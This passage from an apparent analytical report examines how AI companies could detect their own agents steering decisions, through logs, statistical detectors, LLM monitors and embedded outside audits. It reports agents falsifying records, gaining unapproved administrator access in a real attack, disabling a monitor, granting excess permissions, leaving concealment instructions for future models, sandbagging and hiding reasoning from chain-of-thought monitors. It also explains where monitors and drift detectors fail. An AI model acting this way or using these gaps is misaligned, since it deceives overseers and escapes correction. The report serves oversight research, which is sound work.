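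They found falsified entries, which misrepresented what the agent had done, in roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. Their search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. They also looked for subtler falsification and found none. They acknowledge that a good enough forgery would leave no sign in the transcript, but they would have expected to see some mediocre attempts first. That argument is reasonable for agents that were sharing their experiments openly, but it would be much weaker for agents that had practiced elsewhere.

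OpenAI, in contrast, states that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of commands, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different copies of the record, or OpenAI may not be counting the small tests. An investigator can't resolve this from the two reports, but could check against a second log of the same commands made outside the agents' environment.

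Keeping the main copy of the logs where agents couldn't reach it did help. Some agents realized they could edit log files in their own working environment, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. The message board had weaker protection. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out.

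### Anthropic's three months of unread transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had been behind the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident was in April.

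In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environments had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognized that the target was real. Anthropic saw no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, so these were accidents rather than steering.

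The evidence was already in the transcripts, and Anthropic took two days to find it once it started looking. An unread log can help a later investigation, but someone has to read it to detect an intrusion in the first place. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had been able to reach had noticed the intrusion.

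Reading runs at random would have been a poor remedy, because people would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six bad ones. A network meter could have detected the bad runs with far less work, because these environments should have had no internet traffic, and any outside connection was a discrepancy.

The evidence also has to survive until somebody looks for it. The days in the table run from the event to the date the developer recognized it.

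| Event | Date | Recognized | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first leave each other messages | 12 May | About 26 May | 14 |
| They gain administrator access to the package service | 26 June | 5 July | 9 |
| They first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 |

Keeping logs for 30 days would have been enough for the first three events, but not for Anthropic's earliest. Even 90 days would have been too short if that event happened before 25 April. Anthropic has said that these records still existed, but not how long it keeps such records.

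Tracing the origins of an incident takes longer still. OpenAI dated the first file that agents wrote to the package service to 20 April, 91 days before it connected the agents with Hugging Face. It had replaced the service with an empty copy on 6 July, and might have lost the April date if it had not kept the old storage. Investigating slow steering would require keeping records even longer. If a three-person team takes half a year to detect a five-point tilt, as in the earlier calculation, investigators will want records from before the comparison began. A year would be a sensible minimum for records of decisions.

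### Logs too long for people to read

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take that person nearly 100 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents' deception look milder than it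 was.

Hugging Face wanted AI to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that suspects its own agents should likewise have another developer's model ready in advance. AI monitors can also read logs continuously, though someone then has to check the monitors too.

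Much of the reconciliation above can be done without such a reader. A short program that people wrote and understand can add up GPU-hours or list the accounts that nobody approved. It would be wise to run these checks first and use the less reliable reader only on the mismatches they find.

### Logging code and accurate records

At a company where agents write most of the code, they will probably maintain the logging code too unless somebody forbids it. A change that stops recording one kind of event could look like routine cleanup, and it might be just that. The agent mentioned earlier that removed its own monitor in October 2026 did so while copying code from another project.

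Staff can test whether the log is complete by performing known actions at random times and checking that each one reaches the log store. If three out of 100 fail to arrive, the company can estimate that it is losing roughly 3% of such records. The test actions have to run through ordinary agent accounts, because a log that handled employees' accounts differently from agents' accounts would otherwise pass. The test covers only the kinds of action that staff think to try.

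Even a complete and accurate log may contain nothing that looks wrong. In the compute-triage example, every entry would be true and the GPU-hours would match the bill exactly. Investigators could still count how often capability projects won if they classified the cases themselves. But if an agent never searched for promising safety experiments, the log would contain no rejected options to count.

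## Finding abnormal patterns in agent behavior

A company can search its logs for steering in two ways. It can have a monitor, usually another language model, read each transcript for known kinds of misconduct, such as using a password that nobody gave the agent. Or it can run a statistical detector, which compares measurements of the agents' activity with a baseline and flags large departures without judging whether anything was wrong. People often call both methods anomaly detection. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) puts both under that heading, but it distinguishes between detectors that use signals calculated from a run and monitors that keep the content and have a model judge it.

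The two methods miss different things. If agents have always left bad runs out of the weekly report, a monitor told to look for omissions can flag the first report it reads. A statistical detector would find nothing unusual, because each report resembles the last. In the compute-triage example, the statistical detector can catch the bias but the monitor would miss it, because the bias shows up only in a count.

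### What to measure

A statistical detector needs features, which are quantities it can calculate for every agent or run. Each feature can change for innocent reasons.

| Feature | Change that might indicate steering | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions used | An agent that writes reports starts changing access rights | Its team gave it a new duty |
| Resources requested | One kind of job asks for more GPUs than similar jobs used before | The team moved to a larger model |
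| Contacts between agents | Agents on unrelated projects keep writing to the same files | Both projects adopted a shared tool |
| Decision rates | Agents approve one class of request more often | That class now submits better requests |

Software outside the agent can record most of this. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the tools an agent calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, so it works without access to the agent's reasoning. *AgentSpy* (2026) records every program an agent starts, along with its network traffic, and summarizes each run as a graph of commands, files and outside machines. The graphs distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. Among runs that passed all their tests, the analysis found unrelated activity in 18% and agents reading the grading files in 7%. Such oddities are worth knowing about, but a detector that raised an alarm for each one would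 raise too many to be useful.

This approach is poorly suited to detecting slanted reports. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, since it looks like ordinary text and tool use. Reading the transcript may not help either. The same paper cites a study of agents that wrongly reported success, in which no combination of five judge models and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

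### The baseline and the threshold

Staff have to build a separate baseline for each type of work, because a company-wide average would hide some abnormal behavior. For example, an agent that drafts reports should never need administrator rights, but an average that includes agents that maintain servers, which use those rights every day, would hide the report writer's first use of them. For each type of work, staff record the usual value of a feature and how much it varies, and decide whether to keep the baseline fixed or update it with recent data.

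The threshold is how large a departure must be to raise an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chooses the threshold t that maximizes R₁(t), the share of bad runs flagged, while keeping R₀(t), the share of harmless runs flagged, at or below a limit α.

A company can stay within its overall limit on false alarms while one team far exceeds it. Suppose a security team accounts for 5% of the traffic, and 1.5% of its harmless runs set off alarms because its agents handle attack code all day. If the rate elsewhere is 0.026%, the company-wide rate is still 0.1%. Three quarters of the false alarms would come from the security team, and reviewers would probably learn to ignore that team's alarms.

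### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the compute-triage agents decide 100 contested cases a week. A fair process would give capability projects 50 wins on average, with a standard deviation of five. If staff set an alarm at 65 wins, three standard deviations above the average, agents that favored capability projects 55% of the time would set it off in only about one week in 40.

A cumulative-sum test adds up the weekly excess instead of judging each week alone:

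Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 52.5)

Here xₜ is the number of capability wins in week t, and 52.5 is halfway between the fair average and the 55 that staff want to detect. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it. In this example, staff raise an alarm when it exceeds 25, or five standard deviations. The total falls by 2.5 in an average week when the process is fair, so it keeps returning to zero. If capability wins average 55 a week, it rises by 2.5 in an average week and reaches 25 after about ten weeks.

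| Week | Capability wins | Wins minus 52.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 51 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 58 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 55 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 49 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 7 | 56 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 9 | 59 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 57 | 4.5 | 27 |

The alarm comes in week 10, although no week had more than 60 wins. The test would usually miss agents that gave capability projects 52% of the slots, because their total would lose half a point in an average week and seldom climb far. To catch them, staff could subtract 51 instead of 52.5, but they would then need a higher threshold to avoid more false alarms, and real alarms would come later.

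### Ten steered transcripts in ten million

Steering may also be rare and concentrated, which makes it hard to find among the many harmless transcripts. Suppose agents steered in 10 of 10 million transcripts, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (9,999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Reading all the flagged transcripts at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

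Yet this detector is very good. On a benchmark where half the transcripts contained misconduct, 99.9% of its alarms would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misconduct than real traffic does, so their scores are a poor guide to how many alarms will be real in use. It adds that companies set the false-alarm limit based on how much people can review.

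The example's numbers are small for a large developer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles figures published by Anthropic, whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the example's ten million is about a day's traffic. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week.

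### Triage and grouping

In triage, a slower and more careful reader, usually another model, checks the flagged transcripts before people see them. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People then receive about 107 transcripts, about seven of them true alarms, and can read them in 27 hours. The company detects 72% of the steered transcripts instead of 90%, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. But if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and passes on a fifth of the false alarms, people still have to read 2,000 of them.

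OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer chain of this kind, which the company introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

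Any of these filters can discard a true alarm. At Anthropic, about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so detection depends almost entirely on the automated stages. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of attacks, but not how many of those reach human review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic also sometimes updates its filters without measuring the effect on how much they miss.

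Staff could rank the alarms without dismissing any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes this approach, and its ranking neither certifies any alarm as safe nor changes the monitor's original decisions. But if staff have time to review only 50 of 10,000 alarms, they in effect dismiss the rest. The scores also have to be fine enough to rank by. If a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless transcript in 10,000, about 1,000 harmless transcripts in the example will score 10, and no threshold can separate transcripts with the same score.

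Grouping transcripts can help if the steered ones have something in common, such as the project they come from. Suppose the 10 million transcripts come from 2,000 projects of equal size, so each project has about five false alarms. If all ten steered transcripts belong to one project, that project will have about 14 alarms. Staff who examine every project with at least 12 alarms have an 85% chance of including the one with the steered transcripts, and they read about 150 alarms instead of 10,000.

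That calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across projects, but some projects produce far more than others, so staff would have to compare each project with its own history. If the ten transcripts come from ten projects, grouping them by project reveals nothing. Staff would then have to try other groupings, such as by dataset or by the decision the work informs, and each new grouping would add more false alarms.

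Searching for an event that has already happened is easier because staff know what to look for, but the search can still be very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts, about 2%, for closer review while looking for models that had reached the open internet. One incident from January was not discovered until August.

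### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI published the best-known figures on live monitoring in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read internal coding agents' full transcripts, including their chains of thought, within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level and sent it to people for review. In five months it covered tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

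A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, few enough for people to read. The monitor flagged no scheming, but how reassuring that is depends on how often it misses cases, which OpenAI said it could not confidently measure in open-ended real traffic without dedicated tests. If the monitor would catch only one case of scheming in ten, it would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 28 cases.

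The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior, and slow steering is seldom obvious. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. However, *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review by miclchen, quotes a passage in which OpenAI called that test unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways. The monitors covered more than 99.9% of the coding agents' traffic, but they did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

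OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming, but it classed deception and concealed uncertainty as "common", which it used to mean less than 1% of traffic. Half a percent of 20 million transcripts would be 100,000. A slightly slanted summary would probably be one of these mild cases, and nobody would treat it as urgent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the final turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across three kinds of connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

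Neither model received a severity 4 flag, which marks an act that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan. But 13.62% of Astra's runs received a flag at severity 1 or 2. At these rates, 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags and 1.4 million mild ones. Investigators looking for ten steered transcripts would therefore have to separate them from a lot of ordinary misconduct and from false alarms.

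### The declining value of Astra's chain of thought

Transcript monitors work much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which this access raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that its newest model, Astra, was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

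OpenAI gave a monitor either the chain of thought, the actions or the full transcript, and asked it questions about what the model had done. Astra was generally easier to monitor than Sol from actions alone, but harder from the chain of thought or the full transcript. It was harder mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length.

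Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI instructed the models to do things like avoid certain words while reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also needs written reasoning less. AISI estimated that without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the math problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

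To see what this might do to detection, OpenAI instructed the models to misbehave and hide it. A sensitive monitor with the full transcript caught nearly all sabotage of the company's own systems. Deliberately poor work was much harder to catch. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring detected almost none of it from either model on a test of dangerous knowledge, and less than half on a coding test, even when nobody had told the model to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. Doing some work worse than other work is one of the five routes to steering.

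OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra therefore seems to seldom use its ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misconduct that takes long planning should still leave traces. But OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring if the decline continues, and it is investigating alternatives that examine a model's internal activity.

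Other developers could make models' reasoning harder to read by changing how the models are built. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The experts worried more about the precedent than about the effect on Astra, and OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can measure their own models. Detectors that count permissions or decisions don't use the chain of thought, so they become more valuable as the chain of thought becomes less informative.

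### Why capture may look normal

Statistical detectors can miss a bias that predates the company's records. If the agents already favored capability projects, the 55% share becomes the baseline, and a cumulative-sum test will raise no alarm as long as the bias stays the same. A test that looks for changes in both directions would raise an alarm when somebody corrected the bias. The company needs a baseline from another source, such as the choices people make in a human-only project or a share that the leadership sets.

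A baseline that moves with recent data can hide steering that grows slowly. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this weakness in network security tools, which detect abrupt changes well but may lose sensitivity when abnormal behavior persists. Suppose the capability share rises from 50% by half a point a week. Each week's share is then only 2.25 points above the average of the previous eight weeks, which is less than the 2.5 points that the cumulative-sum test subtracts, so the drift alone would never set off the alarm. With the baseline fixed at 50%, the same drift would set it off in about week 15.

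A new model can set off many alarms on the day it arrives even when nobody is steering, because it may write more code per task or call different tools. Staff then have good reason to start a new baseline. But if a new model arrives every four weeks and the cumulative-sum test restarts each time, the test will typically detect only a tilt of about nine points or more before the next restart. Staff could reset the baselines for tool use and keep those for decisions, because a better model may work differently but that doesn't justify awarding contested slots differently.

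Coordination is hard to detect because each agent's part can be harmless. One agent might leave an option off a list, another might schedule a rival project late, and a third might describe the delay as routine. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which outsiders split a harmful cybersecurity task across many accounts. Its monitor groups related material from different transcripts and sends only rare, suspicious groups to a language model, which reads the material in each group together. It caught more attacks, and caught them earlier, than a comparable monitor that read transcripts separately. Determined attackers could still hide some of the evidence.

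Transcripts of steering would be harder to group than transcripts of a cyberattack. The steps of an attack add up to something recognizably harmful, but an omitted option and a delayed job may have nothing in common except the project they hurt. An investigator would have to group transcripts by their effect on the company's decisions, and most logs don't record that effect.

### Models that monitor their own kind

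Developers tend to use their most capable model as the monitor. This may well be the same model that does the work, so a single flaw could make both the agent and its monitor fail. According to miclchen's summary of a discussion of OpenAI's March figures, OpenAI replied that several different monitors, including older models, check every transcript, and conceded that it needs to do more to measure whether monitors and agents collude.

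The reply works to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes. A company could use two monitors, each with the 90% detection and 0.1% false-alarm rates of the earlier example, and count only transcripts that both flag. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the company gets about eight true alarms and ten false ones from 10 million transcripts. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it gets nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones, as before.

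Older models provide some of this difference, and an archived one may predate any influence that agents have had on training. But older models are also worse at spotting misconduct in transcripts. In February 2026 research described by miclchen, OpenAI found that more capable models were better at spotting it in real conversations, and that o1, released little more than a year earlier, was not good enough for the job. A recent model from another developer would avoid this trade-off, but the company would have to run it on its own machines or show a competitor its transcripts.

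Staff can measure how much a second monitor adds by giving both monitors the same 200 transcripts, each containing an example of misconduct that a person wrote into it. If each monitor misses 20 and the misses are unrelated, about two transcripts should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second monitor adds little, because it catches only five of the 20 that the first one missed.

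## Outside audits of a developer's internal AI use

A company's agents may already influence the staff and software that run its honeypots, logs and monitors, so these checks may not be independent. Outside auditors start out more independent, but they can detect steering only if they can see how the company uses its agents. Before 2026, developers gave outsiders little chance to see this.

### What an interface leaves out

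Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, which accepts text and returns the model's output. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the work of those teams included looking for scheming and deception and measuring how well the model could work alone on long tasks.

Suppose two companies run the same model. In one, people choose every experiment and the agents only write code. In the other, the agents settle contested requests for computing power and favor capability projects 55% of the time, as in the compute-triage example. An evaluator who prompts the model through an API gets the same answers from both companies. The evaluator can't see what tasks and permissions each company gives its agents or who checks the agents' decisions.

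Outsiders may test a different model from the one that does the company's work. Developers keep some models for internal use, and Charnock and colleagues note that these may escape outside evaluation because a planned public release usually triggers it.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators can test the company's live systems, question its staff and read its internal records, then compare what they find. For example, a written policy might require a person to approve every new permission for an agent. The engineer responsible might admit that she approves them 50 at a time, and the access records might include permissions she never saw. Outsiders who remotely tested a copy built by the developer would have trouble confirming that it matched the original systems, which change with every new model and tool.

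### Seven choices that shape an audit

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices a developer and its evaluators must make before an audit begins: scope, sources of information, duration, timing, terms, publication and escalation.

An audit's scope matters most for detecting capture. The proposal recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access and do, and whether its models remain aligned during training and use. Evaluators who did this well might find a rogue deployment, but they could still give the compute-triage company a clean report, because its agents stay within their permissions and every justification they write is true. The proposal's most relevant suggestion is that models grade many transcripts to produce overall figures while people read a smaller sample. An audit for capture would also need a list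 of the decisions that agents make or prepare, and a count of which options are chosen.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access to information as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluators. Interviews are especially valuable for detecting capture because agents don't write what employees say. However, much of what employees know may come from agents' reports. Employees may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that the evaluators can't read.

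A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time before they understand the company's systems. They could instead stay until they have answered an agreed set of questions, or stay permanently. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because internal systems change so quickly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners work continuously inside banks with assets above $500 billion. A long stay also lets evaluators observe enough decisions to detect a slight tilt in them. In three weeks they would have to rely mostly on old records, which agents may have written. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere review the findings periodically.

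Timing matters more when visits are short. A developer that decides each time whether to invite evaluators may do so mainly when it expects good news. A fixed timetable removes that choice but gives the company time to prepare. The two sides can also agree to hold a review after certain events, such as a serious incident. That works only if the developer notices and reports the event, and AI agents may capture a company without causing one. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits to see normal conditions. Evaluators at an AI company need vetting and equipment first, so they could more easily surprise the company with their choice of records than by arriving unannounced.

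The agreement should guarantee evaluators access, protect them from lawsuits over good-faith testing, and keep them independent. For Charnock and colleagues, independence means that evaluators control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and receive no payments that depend on their findings. Charnock and colleagues don't recommend excluding everyone with past connections to a developer, because too few qualified people would remain.

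Public disclosure of an audit can range from nothing to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Announcing only that an audit took place could do harm if readers took it to mean that all was well.

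Finally, someone has to act on serious findings. Charnock and colleagues would give that duty to a named senior employee. If the response is inadequate, the findings could go to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. Where agents summarize documents for executives, evaluators should deliver such findings in person, because the agents might soften a written warning before it reaches the board.

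### The audits so far

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. The table compares it with later ones, including two by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

| Engagement | People and time | Access | Result | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Several previously unknown gaps in coverage | Public report with redactions |
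| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Several previously unknown gaps in coverage | Broad summary only |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 29 July to 16 August | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' message board and nine researchers | An account of the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack | Detailed report, from which OpenAI could redact nonpublic information |
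| METR at Anthropic, from 15 October | Six people, ongoing | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Ongoing | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people, four months | Agreed models, data and staff | None published by late November | Two reports, with redactions |

The two earliest engagements in the table were pilots, and both found gaps in coverage that the developers had missed. The Anthropic pilot took about 15 working days and the OpenAI pilot at most 32, counting both researchers. Since both of these small efforts found gaps, there are probably more. Steering could have gone unseen in such gaps, though a gap isn't evidence that steering occurred.

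According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, though METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. OpenAI told its evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reported that they had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only the summary. The evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted, so outsiders couldn't judge how much was missing.

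METR and Redwood's other engagement at OpenAI, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, began as a two-day visit. OpenAI twice invited the team back, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and run more experiments, and later to provide a fuller set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for this work but accepted the computing credits they needed to analyze the data.

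METR's arrangement at Anthropic since October goes much further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access, which only METR has. Organizations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require METR to make redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly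 whether it thinks they were justified.

METR's 5 November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is more relevant to capture than any test of monitors, because it concerns who does the work and who directs it. The review took 11 weeks, so METR must have started it by late August, before the October arrangement. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk".

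### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The agreements of 16 November give four organizations narrower assignments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyze models while OpenAI trains them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehavior that existing tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

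Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several critics of these agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood before the company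 fired him and two other safety employees, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The limits on conversation seriously hinder a search for capture. A researcher who noticed that her proposals kept disappearing from agents' lists might mention it to a colleague on Slack long before she reported it. OpenAI also would not know whom to approve for an interview about a problem its leaders had not noticed.

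### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment comes closest to a search for steering by a company's own models. It will examine whether models subvert their developer's intentions, which here means covertly working against them. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests, including ones that try to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
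3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Some evidence already counts against the claim about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. The instructions do not show what caused the behavior, but Apollo can look for the cause because it will have access to training data, rewards and intermediate versions of the models. The claim about tests is only as strong as the tests, since a model may behave well because it recognizes them.

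The conclusions Apollo can draw about internal use depend heavily on whether subversive reasoning is detectable. A clean record is weaker evidence that no subversion occurred when models such as GPT-6 Astra reveal less of their reasoning in their chains of thought.

All four claims could be true even at a company whose agents are steering it. The agents that triage compute might favor capability projects because of a quirk of training, without covertly working against anyone. To cover this case, Apollo would need another claim, such as "agents' decisions match the priorities that the leadership set", and would have to count decisions to test it.

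UA.News reports that Apollo has not said when the pilot will start. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

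### What the law requires

Embedded assessments remain voluntary. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Charnock and colleagues cite three sets of rules that address some of the same issues.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer does the assessment and writes the summary, so if its AI agents prepare both, officials may receive the same slanted account as the executives.

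Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. They must also hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with this section of the law. Because the audit tests legal compliance, an auditor could approve a captured company whose framework never mentions how much its AI agents decide.

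The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. An evaluator could satisfy this by running good tests through an API, but those tests can't distinguish between the two companies described above.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator who works inside the company will overhear conversations and pick up undocumented methods, and CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take such knowledge to rivals. Employees may also tell an evaluator about concerns they never raised with management, and a court may later order the evaluator to hand over notes. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court order that required the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites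 scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

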